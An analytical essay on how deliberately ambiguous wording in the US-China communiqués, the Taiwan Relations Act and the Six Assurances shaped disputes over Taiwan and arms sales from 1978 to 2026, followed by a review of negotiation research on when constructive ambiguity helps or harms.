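The Chinese knew early on that Washington intended to keep selling arms to Taiwan. After Brzezinski's visit in May, American officials believed that Beijing had tacitly accepted future sales. In September Carter told Chai that trade with Taiwan would include "the restrained sale of some very carefully selected defensive arms". He argued that Taiwan might otherwise buy elsewhere or build nuclear weapons. Chai answered that such sales would violate the spirit of the Shanghai Communiqué. During the talks, Carter also approved Taiwan's request to co-produce another 48 F-5E fighters and to buy 500 Maverick missiles and 400 laser-guided bomb kits, according to another memorandum from Brzezinski.

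On December 4 Han stated China's "emphatic objection" to arms sales after normalization. He also dismissed the nuclear argument, saying that Beijing would know how to deal with Taiwan if it acquired such weapons. Somebody in the White House, perhaps Brzezinski, wrote beside the passage, "Acceptance de facto?" Brzezinski told Carter that Han's wording strongly implied that China knew the sales would go on and would not let them prevent normalization. He wanted Woodcock to test this inference, and he was right to be careful, because Han could have been putting a protest on record after China had resigned itself to the sales, or still trying to stop them.

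Deng took over the talks himself and received Woodcock on December 13. His interpreter translated the one-page English draft of the communiqué aloud, and Deng accepted it without waiting for a written Chinese version, according to *Arms Sales to Taiwan Almost Destroyed Sino-U.S. Relationship* (Fu, 2011), a newspaper column that retells the account in Ezra Vogel's biography of Deng. Deng asked the Americans to sell Taiwan no arms during 1979, while the defence treaty was still in force. But he expressed this unclearly, which created the impression that sales would stop for good. Brzezinski noticed this impression when he talked to Chai in Washington.

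Holbrooke raised the same problem from the American side. The White House had kept him out of the final negotiations, and he first saw the full communiqué late on December 12. It did not mention arms sales, and he warned that Congress would never accept it. Brzezinski then told Woodcock to see Deng again and make the American position unmistakable.

Woodcock and Deng met at four in the afternoon on December 15, eighteen hours before the announcement. In his *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Liaison Office in China (Woodcock)*, Woodcock reported that he confirmed the plan to keep selling arms after 1979 and that Deng said emphatically that he could not agree. Deng argued that the sales would preserve the essence of the defence treaty, block a peaceful settlement and leave force as the last resort.

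Woodcock replied that no American administration could deny arms to Taiwan and that Washington did not expect China to agree. He promised that American officials would never misrepresent the Chinese view or imply that Beijing had consented. He added that American opinion would change with time, which would make the question easier to handle, and that 1979 gave both sides a year of breathing space.

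By Woodcock's account, Deng stopped arguing about midway through their conversation and began looking for a way to manage the disagreement. He repeatedly urged that Carter avoid direct answers about arms sales, because a public statement would force China to respond and a quarrel would spoil the announcement. He suggested that the two governments could discuss the matter later. Deng then asked whether to postpone the documents or go ahead. He agreed to go ahead after Woodcock repeated that American answers would take Chinese sensitivities into account. Woodcock concluded that the two sides could "agree to disagree" but that Deng would not give Washington "a free ride".

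Other accounts describe an angrier meeting. According to China-US Focus, Deng "exploded with fury". In Fu's version, Deng asked what they should do about the one unsolved problem, and Woodcock answered that Americans would come to accept Taiwan as part of China and support unification. Woodcock's cable gives a much weaker assurance, that Washington had no intention of opposing a peaceful settlement. The cable is the better evidence on this point because Woodcock wrote it for his superiors immediately after the meeting and sent them the full transcript. But he favoured going ahead and may have played down Deng's anger.

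Deng had several reasons to proceed. He was getting all three conditions, and he had reserved the right to bring up arms sales again. He worried about the Soviet Union as much as Brzezinski did, and during his visit to Washington he told Carter that he intended to attack Vietnam. He was about to launch his economic reforms at a party meeting that month. Fu adds that many officials in both countries expected Taiwan and the mainland to unite within a few years. If Deng did too, he probably thought the arms problem would soon disappear.

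Deng accepted that continued US arms sales to Taiwan would not stop normalization, but he did not consent to the sales. Woodcock had told Deng that he did not expect consent. In 1982, President Reagan approved draft wording for a new communiqué, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Arms Sales Issue*. The draft said that the two sides had not settled the question in the normalization talks and that China had reserved the right to raise it again. That is more accurate than Carter's 2007 description of China's acceptance of continued defensive sales as key to the agreement, reported in Schearf's *Arms Sales To Taiwan Key To China-US Relations*, if Carter meant that China had consented.

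By the evening of December 15, neither government could honestly claim that the other had hidden its position, but they had still not agreed on how many weapons Washington would sell, of what quality or for how long. Woodcock's remark about changing public opinion gave Deng some reason to expect that the sales would fade away, but it committed nobody to reducing them. In the message that Vance and Brzezinski sent to Taipei, by contrast, Carter assured Taiwan's president that he would honour the orders already approved and that Taiwan could resume buying selected defensive weapons after a year.

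### One sentence in two languages

The sentence about Taiwan's status changed between 1972 and 1979 in both languages.

| | Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 | Normalization communiqué, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view that Taiwan is part of China | "All Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" | The view is "the Chinese position" |
| English verb | "Acknowledges" | "Acknowledges" |
| Chinese verb | *Renshi dao* (is aware of) | *Chengren* (recognizes or admits) |
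| Further American comment on the view | "Does not challenge" it | None |
| China's government, according to the United States | No comment | The People's Republic, as "sole legal government" |

The 1972 wording, which the Nixon Foundation quotes, relied on a view that Beijing and Taipei shared. The 1979 document refers to "the Chinese position," which most naturally means Beijing's, because Washington recognized Beijing as China's government in the same document. The 1979 English wording is therefore closer to China's claim in one respect. But it omits the 1972 promise not to challenge that claim, although the general reaffirmation of the Shanghai Communiqué's principles may preserve it.

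Carter knew that Beijing read more into the English than he did. On December 4 Han said that the United States had acknowledged in 1972 "that there is but one China", omitting the qualification that this is what all Chinese maintain. Han also said that Washington had reaffirmed that Taiwan province was part of the People's Republic. Carter underlined this and wrote in the margin, "We have not—stick to Shanghai language."

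His negotiators kept the verb from the Shanghai Communiqué in English and did not check the Chinese. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, Oksenberg (1979) admitted to Brzezinski on January 3 that the White House had never seen the Chinese translation in the days before the announcement. Stapleton Roy, an American diplomat in Beijing, had noticed *chengren* late on December 15, in a Chinese text that the Americans received at the end of the meeting with Deng, but the liaison office did not alert Vance or Brzezinski. The Chinese had given assurances that the choice of verb made no substantive difference, and several dictionaries in the office supported this. The talks were secret, the announcement was hours away, and the negotiators had worked in English.

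The change mattered because the Chinese text also uses *chengren* where the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing. The Chinese therefore has one verb for how Washington treats both the government and its position on Taiwan, while the English has two. *Chengren* can still be read as admitting that China holds a position without adopting it, but it makes the American distinction much harder to see.

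Oksenberg expected linguists to notice the discrepancy, and he prepared three replies: both governments had worked from the English text, which kept the verb used in the Shanghai Communiqué; the United States had signed nothing, and its view was expressed in the English text; and Britain had also used "acknowledge" in English where the Chinese text had *chengren*. Brzezinski underlined the words "expressed in the English" and wrote, "Yes." Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher later told a Senate hearing that Washington regarded the English as "the binding text", as quoted in a reference article, *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations*.

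Australia's 1972 communiqué has the same pairing of verbs, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Translation and violence*, so Beijing did not invent the translation to trap the Americans. But this precedent does not show that Beijing understood *chengren* in the weak English sense in any of these documents, and the article lists "accepts" and "agrees" among the word's meanings.

Beijing has not needed to reject the English wording. The Foreign Ministry's own English account uses "acknowledges", while the official Chinese text uses *chengren*. The communiqué has no clause about which language prevails, so each government can show its public an official text that supports its reading. The discrepancy began as an oversight on the American side, whereas delegates knew about the mismatch between the French and English versions of Resolution 242 before they voted. It counts as constructive ambiguity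 only because both governments later found it useful and did not change it.

### Exact acts and open claims

The negotiators were most exact about what each government had to do, setting dates for recognition, the exchange of ambassadors and the end of the US defence treaty with Taiwan, and giving US troops four months to leave the island. They were least exact about the points on which each government could not give way. Carter could not endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan or abandon the island's defence, and Deng could not renounce force. The sovereignty claim was the easiest of these to leave open, because Washington could go on acknowledging it for decades without doing anything more. The question of force could also stay open as long as China did not use it.

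Arms sales were different because Washington would have to decide year after year what to sell, and Beijing could see and count each decision. The negotiators treated the sales as a matter of principle that could wait, although in practice the sales needed terms as exact as those for the troop withdrawal. Neither government could have accepted such terms in December 1978. If Woodcock had insisted on a written right to sell, or Deng on a date for the last sale, there would probably have been no communiqué.

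## How did the points left open in 1979 lead to charges of bad faith?

Woodcock and Deng put off the argument over arms sales in December 1978, but it returned within three months. Congress had played no part in the secret talks, and early in 1979 it took up bills on how the United States would deal with Taiwan, which it no longer recognized. Ever since, Beijing has accused Washington of breaking its word, and Washington has often answered by citing documents that Beijing never accepted.

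### The Taiwan Relations Act

When the Chinese ambassador protested the bills on March 3, Holbrooke reaffirmed Carter's commitment not to accept a law inconsistent with the terms of normalization. This did not satisfy Beijing, and on March 16 Foreign Minister Huang Hua called in Woodcock, by then the American ambassador, and read him a statement. According to Woodcock's report, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in China to the Department of State* (1979), Huang charged that the bills would preserve part of the defence treaty and make American relations with Taiwan official. In the Senate's version, for example, any American law that referred to a foreign government would also apply to Taiwan.

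Carter signed the Taiwan Relations Act on April 10. Congress declared in it that the United States would regard any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo as a threat to peace in the region and "of grave concern". The act did not promise to defend the island, but it made a firmer commitment on weapons. Under section 3 of *Public Law 96-8* (1979), the United States "will make available" the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The President and Congress are to decide what to supply "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan" (text from "The World and Japan" Database, 1979). The word "solely" excludes Beijing's objections from that decision. In December, Deng had tolerated an arms sales policy that a later president might have let lapse, but by April it was a law that no president could repeal alone.

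The law did not contradict the normalization communiqué, which did not mention arms. Beijing's best textual argument is that Washington had agreed to keep only "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan, and a legal duty to equip their armed forces is hard to describe that way. But Huang overstated his case. He told Woodcock that the United States had acknowledged that Taiwan was part of China, when it had acknowledged only that this was the Chinese position. He also said that Washington had accepted Taiwan's return as a matter within China's sovereignty, but that claim came from China's unilateral statement.

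In *Taiwan Relations Act Statement on Signing H.R. 2479 Into Law*, Carter (1979) called the Act consistent with the understandings he had reached with Beijing and said he would use the discretion Congress had given him in keeping with them. This suggests he knew that a less careful president could use it differently. According to declassified files quoted in the Taipei Times (2018), Deng complained to Vice President Walter Mondale later that year that American dealings with Taiwan had made its president, Chiang Ching-kuo, "very cocky". Mondale answered that Washington would try to make him less so.

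### The communiqué of August 17, 1982

Beijing raised the issue of arms sales again in October 1981, as Deng had reserved the right to do, and the two governments negotiated for ten months. China wanted an end date for the sales. In late May 1982 a State Department officer carried a one-sentence typed draft to the embassy in Beijing, as he recalls in China Business Intelligence's *Remembering August 1982 Communique*. Under the draft, the United States would "gradually diminish and ultimately cease arms sales to Taiwan".

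The published wording is much softer. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*, Washington states that it does not seek a "long-term policy" of arms sales to Taiwan, accepts a ceiling on their quantity and quality, and "intends" to reduce them gradually. Each of these promises can be read in two ways. Reagan's officials set out the American reading in secret cables and memoranda, mostly before the communiqué appeared.

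| Wording in the communiqué | Reading that supports Beijing's charges | American reading in private, July and August 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides" | An introduction; the limits stand on their own | The limits apply only while China pursues a peaceful settlement |
| Sales will not exceed "the level of those supplied in recent years" since normalization | A fixed ceiling | A ceiling that allows more than Washington had sold in the past 18 months |
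| "Intends gradually to reduce" | A promise to sell less | An "expectation" of selling less |
| "Leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution" | The end of the sales | No end date, and no agreement that ending the sales is the goal |

The last phrase is close to what Beijing had asked for, but less definite. China had demanded that the sales stop "within a certain period of time", according to a July 10 cable that the American Institute in Taiwan has published.

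American conservatives thought Reagan had given away too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S., China and the Security of Taiwan* describes the talks as settling "the extent of additional U.S. concessions". It lists Beijing's aims as a say in arms sales, an end date for them, American pressure on Taipei to negotiate, and changes to the Taiwan Relations Act. Beijing obtained none of these in the communiqué. During the talks, national security adviser Clark told Reagan in a memorandum, *Further Negotiations with the Chinese*, that China had dropped its demand for an end date, which Secretary of State George Shultz considered a major gain. Still, Beijing got a ceiling on arms sales and a stated intention to reduce them, neither of which it had in 1979.

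On the day of the announcement, Reagan signed an internal memorandum on how his government should interpret the text. He wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that Taiwan's defence capability "relative to that of the PRC will be maintained", in both quantity and quality.

The communiqué partly supports the idea that the limits depend on peace. In an earlier paragraph, China reiterates its "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification, and Washington makes its promises with that statement "in mind". But "having in mind" is much weaker than "on condition that", and in the same paragraph China calls Taiwan its internal affair. Reagan's sentence about relative capability has no basis in the communiqué, which sets the ceiling by what Washington had sold before. The memorandum ties Taiwan's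 needs to China's strength, so if China acquired better fighters, Washington would have to supply Taiwan with better ones, which the ceiling forbids.

How far Washington deceived Beijing depends on what Beijing knew. In a public statement (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan called the communiqué "mutually satisfactory" and said that arms sales would continue under the Taiwan Relations Act, in the expectation that China's approach to Taiwan would remain peaceful. Beijing therefore knew that Washington linked arms sales to a peaceful approach. It did not have the stricter wording of the memorandum, which the Trump administration declassified only in 2019. It is fair to charge that Reagan signed a joint text while giving his officials an unpublished exception to it.

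### The Six Assurances

Press reports of the talks had worried Taiwan's government. On July 14, 1982, a month before the communiqué, Reagan sent President Chiang a message through James Lilley, head of the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy. The United States had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, consult Beijing about them beforehand, mediate between Taipei and Beijing, revise the Taiwan Relations Act or take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It would also never press Taiwan to negotiate. These became known as the Six Assurances. Lilley's talking points ended with a further promise that "U.S. arms sales to Taiwan will continue."

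Five weeks later Washington told Beijing that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales. The two promises were compatible only because nobody had defined "long-term". Each promise suited the government that received it, and this is the strongest evidence for the Chinese charge that Washington negotiated in bad faith. In Washington's defence, the Taiwan Relations Act was public and Beijing knew that Reagan could not promise to ignore it.

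Washington also did not want the assurances to appear to come from Reagan. When Taipei asked to publish them, Shultz agreed, but he told Lilley that "there should of course be no linkage to President Reagan". Taipei published them on August 17, along with a complaint that Washington had mistaken Beijing's "fallacious" peaceful intention for a sincere one.

Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan are weaker than people often suppose. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020) compares three versions from the summer of 1982 and finds that their verb tenses differ. In the July cable, five of the six describe what the United States had not agreed to in the talks, and only the one about pressing Taiwan to negotiate is a promise about the future. The assurance on sovereignty was in July that Washington had "not agreed to take any position", and in August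 that it had not altered its position. Since 2005 members of Congress have repeatedly introduced resolutions citing an assurance that Reagan never gave, that the United States "would not formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan". Some members of Congress, like Beijing, have therefore made stronger claims about the record over time.

### The F-16 sale of 1992

In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, announced at a fighter plant in Texas that Taiwan could buy 150 F-16s, an order worth about $6 billion. Taiwan's fighters were old, and China had begun to buy modern Su-27s from Russia. Beijing charged that the sale broke the 1982 communiqué and, in protest, stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. Bush replied that the sale would help keep the peace and that he remained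 committed to all three communiqués.

The text supports Beijing on quality, because the F-16 was far more capable than the F-5E, the fighter that the United States was helping Taiwan to build in 1982. Washington could defend the F-16 sale under Reagan's rule that Taiwan's strength should keep pace with China's, but Beijing had not accepted the memorandum containing that rule.

The limit on quantity is harder to judge. The negotiators set no baseline year and did not say whether to count weapons or dollars, or whether to adjust for inflation. From 1992 to 1999 Taiwan signed $9.5 billion in government-to-government arms agreements with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). In December 2025 Washington approved a single $11.1 billion package, which is more than that eight-year total in nominal dollars but less after adjusting for inflation. Without an agreed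 measure, neither side can prove its case from the totals, although they are hard to reconcile with an intention to reduce sales "gradually," leading to a final resolution.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington now argues that it made the 1982 commitments on the premise that China's intentions were peaceful, and that Chinese military intimidation has since called that premise into question. Beijing answers that the arms sales are the violation. Each government treats the other's conduct as the breach that excuses its own. The communiqué has no procedure for deciding which came first, and the negotiators did not define what would count as a departure from a peaceful policy. Washington had reserved that judgment for itself in July 1982, telling Chiang that American intelligence would watch Chinese military production and deployments, and that a significantly more hostile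 stance would "invalidate any understanding".

### One China in two senses

None of the three communiqués contains the phrase "one-China principle" or "one-China policy". Both are later labels for how each government interprets the communiqués, and because they share the words "one China", the following differences are easy to miss.

| | Beijing's one-China principle | Washington's one-China policy |
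|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | Part of China | Washington takes no position |
| What matters | The outcome, which is unification | The process, which must be peaceful |
| Documents | The three communiqués | The three communiqués, the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances |
| Consent of Taiwan's people | Not a condition | A condition, which Washington added later |

Politicians blurred the difference between Washington's "one China" policy and Beijing's "one China" principle, mostly by shortening the wording. Huang Hua left out the words "the Chinese position" in March 1979. Senator Richard Lugar did much the same in 2001 when he wrote that successive administrations "have affirmed that there is one China" and that the two sides should work out a plan for peaceful unification, according to Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan*. Most of that sentence would have been acceptable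 to a Chinese official. Representative Benjamin Gilman had complained to President Clinton in 1999 about the "common misperception" that Washington had conceded that Beijing was the capital of a China that included Taiwan. Beijing benefits from the confusion because it can quote any American who affirms "one China" as a supporter of its principle.

Washington accuses Beijing of rewriting "acknowledges" as "accepts". The English texts support this complaint, though the Chinese text of 1979 is less clear. Beijing accuses Washington of emptying the formula of meaning by adding documents and conditions. This complaint has merit too, since China never agreed to the Taiwan Relations Act or the Six Assurances, and the communiqués do not mention the consent of Taiwan's people. In 1982 the United States also said it had no intention of pursuing "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", so its policy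 was never fully neutral. In 2020 Assistant Secretary of State David Stilwell said the issue of Taiwan's sovereignty had been "decided to be left undecided". That is a reasonable summary of the public record, but Nixon had privately promised Zhou that the United States would make no more statements of this kind.

### The arms package of 2026

In January 2026 Congress informally cleared another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion. eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026) reports that it includes Patriot missiles, a command system and an air defence radar. By early November the White House had still not sent Congress the required formal notification, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026). Officials attributed the delay to American forces' need for munitions in the war with Iran. In June Secretary of State Marco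 Rubio had told senators that the sale was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’* (2026).

Trump gave another reason, calling the arms sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and said he had discussed them with Xi "in great detail". This time the charge of bad faith came from Taiwan's supporters. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, argued that Washington should base its decisions on arms sales on Taiwan's needs and American law, and not use the sales as leverage. The German Marshall Fund considers Trump's position at odds with the spirit of the Six Assurances, which it says include an agreement not to consult Beijing. But Reagan told Taipei only that he had not agreed to consult Beijing, so Trump's conversations with Xi do not break the letter of the assurance. The Taiwan Relations Act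 is a bigger problem for Trump, because using arms sales as a bargaining chip means they are not judged "solely" on Taiwan's needs. He can answer that Congress applied that word to the nature and quantity of the arms, not to their timing.

Washington had delayed arms sales three times before, in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. The German Marshall Fund argues that Beijing sees the latest delay as proof that it has a say in the timing and will be angrier when the sales resume. If that is right, the delay is creating another unwritten expectation, much as Woodcock's remark about changing American opinion did in 1978.

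The two governments are also arguing over whether the United States should say that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence, as Beijing wants. American presidents have usually said that the United States "does not support" it, as Nixon told Zhou in 1972. Under that wording, Washington withholds its help but could accept any outcome that both sides of the Strait accepted peacefully. Saying "opposes" would rule out independence in advance and bring US policy closer to Beijing's principle. In May 2026 Trump came close to expressing opposition when he said, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent." In September Xi urged him to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", as though Washington already held it. Trump did not repeat the phrase, and his officials insisted that policy was unchanged.

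They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence". The readout also quotes Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". It is more trustworthy on this point than most readouts, because Beijing would have preferred "opposes" and would probably have printed it if Trump had said it. Xi asked the American side to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. He did not specify what it was doing right, so Beijing can include the delay in arms sales even though Washington has conceded nothing.

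### Did the ambiguity keep the peace?

China has not gone to war over Taiwan since 1979, and defenders of the arrangement give the ambiguity much of the credit. Representative James Leach told a hearing in 2004 that Taiwan's people had greater security in "political ambiguity", and that the one-China policy and the Taiwan Relations Act had together helped keep the peace. Critics answer that the ambiguity postponed a dispute that got worse as China grew stronger. In 1979 Beijing had little ability to invade, so leaving the question of force open carried little risk for Washington. The promises of 1982 became harder to reconcile with events as China built up its missiles from the early 1990s and Taiwan's voters elected a president in 2000 whom Beijing suspected of seeking independence.

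Both verdicts give the wording too much weight. Leach named a diplomatic formula and an arms law together, and the law works through deterrence rather than wording. The critics would have to show that a clearer text would have held up better. An exact ceiling on arms sales would also have come under strain once China's forces modernized, and Washington might have broken it. But the ambiguity made the quarrel more bitter, because each side could honestly believe that the other had cheated.

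US officials told Chiang in 1982 that they expected "a downgrading of bilateral relations" if Beijing rejected the American terms. They did not predict war. By that estimate, the vague wording preserved diplomatic relations that year, but peace depended on something else.

Trade cannot have kept the peace at first, because China and the United States traded little in 1979. Deterrence and the shared fear of the Soviet Union better explain the quiet of the 1980s, so that decade provides little evidence about the effect of the wording. Korea shows that deterrence can be enough without much help. The two Koreas have avoided another full-scale war since 1953 with little trade and no agreed formula about which of them is the rightful government.

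The more informative cases are those in which one side disturbed the political understanding while military strength and trade stayed roughly the same. The best example is 1995, when the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. Beijing saw this as a breach of Washington's promise to keep its relations with Taiwan unofficial. It fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan that summer and again in March 1996, when Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The balance of forces had not changed much in the months before Lee's visit, which suggests that the understanding had been helping to prevent crises. But the crisis stopped well short of war, at least partly because of the carriers. One episode cannot settle how much the understanding mattered, particularly since Lee was also preparing for Taiwan's first direct presidential election, which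 separately alarmed Beijing.

Chinese records of the decisions in 1982, 1992 and 1995–1996 would be better evidence, but Beijing has not opened them. The ambiguity deserves much of the credit for the peace if China's leaders argued that they could wait because the communiqués kept unification possible, but little if they talked mainly about American warships or lost exports.

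## What does research on negotiation say about when deliberate ambiguity helps or harms?

Taiwan is a single case, so it cannot show how often deliberate ambiguity works. Scholars have also studied it in a water treaty, a Security Council resolution, several peace processes and one large data set. They mostly agree about what ambiguous wording does for negotiators when they sign, but much less about what happens afterwards.

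### What negotiators gain from open wording

The usual starting point is Fred Iklé's *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), which describes a negotiator who repeatedly chooses whether to accept the terms on offer, break off, or go on bargaining. Equivocal language can make the terms acceptable to both sides because it lets them "pretend to agree even where they disagree". Troitskiy similarly argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that, in the closing phase of talks, ambiguity about one important term can help the parties finish.

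Leaders also have to defend an agreement at home. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) found several kinds of deliberate ambiguity in the water annex to the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. Some let each government present the treaty differently to its own public, which defused opposition. Others gave officials room to adjust the water shares in a future crisis without renegotiating the treaty.

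Open wording also gives governments time. Byers calls it a "legal safety valve" that they use in the hope of better circumstances later. But Pehar, in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, treats a quarrel over an ambiguous text as a conflict of beliefs, and argues that only building a shared set of beliefs can assure the parties that the ambiguity will disappear. On this view, the time gained by a ceasefire helps very little unless the two sides' beliefs move closer together.

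Finally, open wording moves the argument from the negotiators to the officials who carry out the deal. This can help because officials argue about actual cases and can settle them one at a time. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows "appropriate measures" against the abuse of patents but does not define abuse. Argentina and Brazil each wrote a definition into national law, and the United States complained about both laws in 2000. The governments settled the complaints before any panel ruled. A ruling would have fixed the clause's meaning for every member, and all three governments had reasons to avoid that.

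Moving a dispute to later talks can also favour one side. Byers points out that members agreed to review the text of the same agreement's contradictory provision on plants, rather than the general question of plant patents. The later talks would therefore start from a treaty designed to strengthen intellectual property, which suited the countries that wanted plant patents.

Weak states sign many ambiguous agreements with much stronger partners. *The strategic logic of international agreement design* (Sampson, 2016) questions the conventional view that they should avoid such agreements because the stronger partner can exploit the ambiguity later. Fischhendler also found deliberate ambiguity where unequal power was combined with high uncertainty and a large loss of sovereignty. One plausible explanation is that a clear text would have recorded the weaker side's defeat, while an ambiguous one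 let it keep arguing for its position. Signing can be reasonable even if the stronger side will probably win most of the later arguments.

Ambiguous wording does not always get both sides to sign. Pehar's main case in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* is the 1999 Rambouillet talks on Kosovo, which produced a draft calling for an international meeting after three years to consider the province's final status. The meeting was to take account of "the will of the people", which the Kosovo Albanians could read as a promise of a vote on independence. It was also to respect the Helsinki Final Act, which Belgrade could read as a guarantee of its borders. The Albanians signed, but Belgrade refused, partly because the draft would have brought NATO troops into Kosovo. NATO began bombing within days.

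### A simple model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two governments have agreed on everything except one point. They can insist on clear wording for it or leave it open.

If having no deal is worth zero, clear wording is worth p(v + s), where p is the chance that the two sides agree on it, v is the value of the rest of the deal, and s is the value of settling the disputed point. Ambiguous wording is worth rv − qc, where r is the share of v that the two sides still obtain, q is the chance of a later dispute over the wording, and c is the harm from that dispute.

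| Wording | Assumptions | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | p = 0.3, v = 10, s = 2 | 0.3 × (10 + 2) | 3.6 |
| Open, in good conditions | r = 1, q = 0.4, c = 8 | (1 × 10) − (0.4 × 8) | 6.8 |
| Open, in bad conditions | r = 0.3, q = 0.9, c = 8 | (0.3 × 10) − (0.9 × 8) | −4.2 |

In good conditions, open wording is worth almost twice as much as clear wording. In bad conditions, it is worse than having no agreement. If the governments keep the full value of the deal (r = 1), open wording is the better choice as long as the chance of a dispute is below 80 percent. If they keep only 30 percent of the value, open wording is worth less than clear wording even without a dispute (3 versus 3.6). If more bargaining could raise the chance of agreeing on clear wording from 30 percent to about 57 percent, clear wording would match open wording even in good conditions. Negotiators who choose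 ambiguity early may therefore be giving up on clear wording too soon.

The share r depends mainly on whether the parties can carry out the rest of the deal without deciding the unresolved point. Two countries can trade and exchange ambassadors while disagreeing about an island's status, but they cannot share a river in a drought without deciding who gets less water. A government can also lower r by treating a loose term as permission to do less than it otherwise would.

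The variable q is the chance that events will force the parties to act on a disagreement they already had when they signed. It rises when officials have to apply the term often, when conditions change so that the two readings require different actions, and when one side can act on its own reading without waiting for the other.

The model assumes that both sides value the deal equally and will always accept open wording, which Rambouillet contradicts. It assigns no value to the possibility that they will settle the point later on better terms. It also treats c as fixed, though the harm from a dispute probably depends on how early somebody deals with it.

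### Firm and flexible wording in 107 countries

The most careful evidence concerns r. Clear and loose promises are hard to compare because governments usually word a promise loosely when they expect it to be hard to keep. If they then fail to keep it, the cause may be that difficulty rather than the wording. To avoid this problem, Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, looked for an agreement whose wording was largely accidental.

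They chose the Paris Principles, a set of UN recommendations for national human rights institutions, independent bodies that monitor a government's conduct. Fifty people from 35 countries, few representing governments, met in Paris for three days in 1991. A working group of four, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted the text in private. The full meeting adopted it on the last day without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later. Governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Features of the Latin American ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, were mostly worded weakly or left out because hardly anyone in the room knew much about that model.

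Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had. The Principles recommended eight of these firmly, mostly with the word "shall", and nine flexibly, mostly with "may", and did not mention the other five. Before 1991, existing institutions had the firm and flexible safeguards about equally often (63 and 64 percent), and the minutes show that participants argued about as much over one group as the other. Experts surveyed later rated the firm ones slightly more important but no easier to adopt.

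For institutions created after the meeting, the estimated chance that a country would adopt a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles did not mention it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. A flexible recommendation made no detectable difference. The gap between unmentioned and firmly recommended safeguards was widest among authoritarian governments, where the chance rose from 0.42 to 0.81. In democracies it rose from 0.60 to 0.73.

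A second comparison suggests that flexible wording may even have done harm. In authoritarian states, the chance of having a safeguard that was recommended in flexible terms fell from 0.64 for institutions created before the Paris meeting to 0.44 for those created after it. Linos and Pegram call this finding more tentative because it compares different countries and the authoritarian sample includes only 30. Their explanation is that a government that wants a good reputation while giving up little will do what outsiders can easily check and cut back elsewhere.

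In Chile, loose wording in a UN text, the Paris Principles, helped the government do less than its neighbours. Most Latin American human rights institutions could hear complaints from individuals, but the one Chile created in 2009 could not. A Chilean minister defended the omission by arguing that the Principles did not make this power indispensable. The UN human rights representative for the region objected that Chile would have the only such institution in Latin America without it.

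These results do not transfer directly to constructive ambiguity between two rival states. The study covers vague terms, options and caveats, rather than wording with two known readings. It measures what governments wrote into their laws, which may differ from what the institutions achieved. Human rights promises also lack the reciprocity of a two-country deal, in which either party can retaliate. Chile's neighbours could not punish it by weakening their own institutions. Linos and Pegram expect firm wording to matter at least as much in other fields, but they are less sure that flexible wording would be as useless when governments have negotiated it themselves.

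The study also provides little evidence about p, the chance of reaching agreement. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, found that vagueness reduced countries' incentive to ratify environmental agreements, contrary to diplomats' usual assumption that loose wording brings more governments in. When countries did ratify vague agreements, their carbon dioxide emissions tended to be higher. The emissions result may partly reflect the kinds of problem that produce vague agreements, but the ratification result is a useful warning that a government may hesitate to join if it cannot tell what it or anyone else would have to do.

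### A water treaty in a drought

The Israel–Jordan annex shows how q can change after signing. Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues (2019) describe detailed terms for dividing the water, and the two governments set seasonal quantities for the Yarmouk River in millions of cubic metres. The annex was less exact about an additional 50 million cubic metres a year of drinking water for Jordan. The two countries would "cooperate in finding sources" for it, but the annex did not specify the source or who would pay. It also had no rule for sharing a shortage.

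In the winter of 1998–99, rainfall in the Jordan Valley fell by 60 percent and the Yarmouk River dropped to its lowest level in 90 years. Israel said it could not deliver Jordan's full share of water. Jordan replied that the treaty made no exception for drought. Each country could defend its position because the negotiators had not said which would bear the loss.

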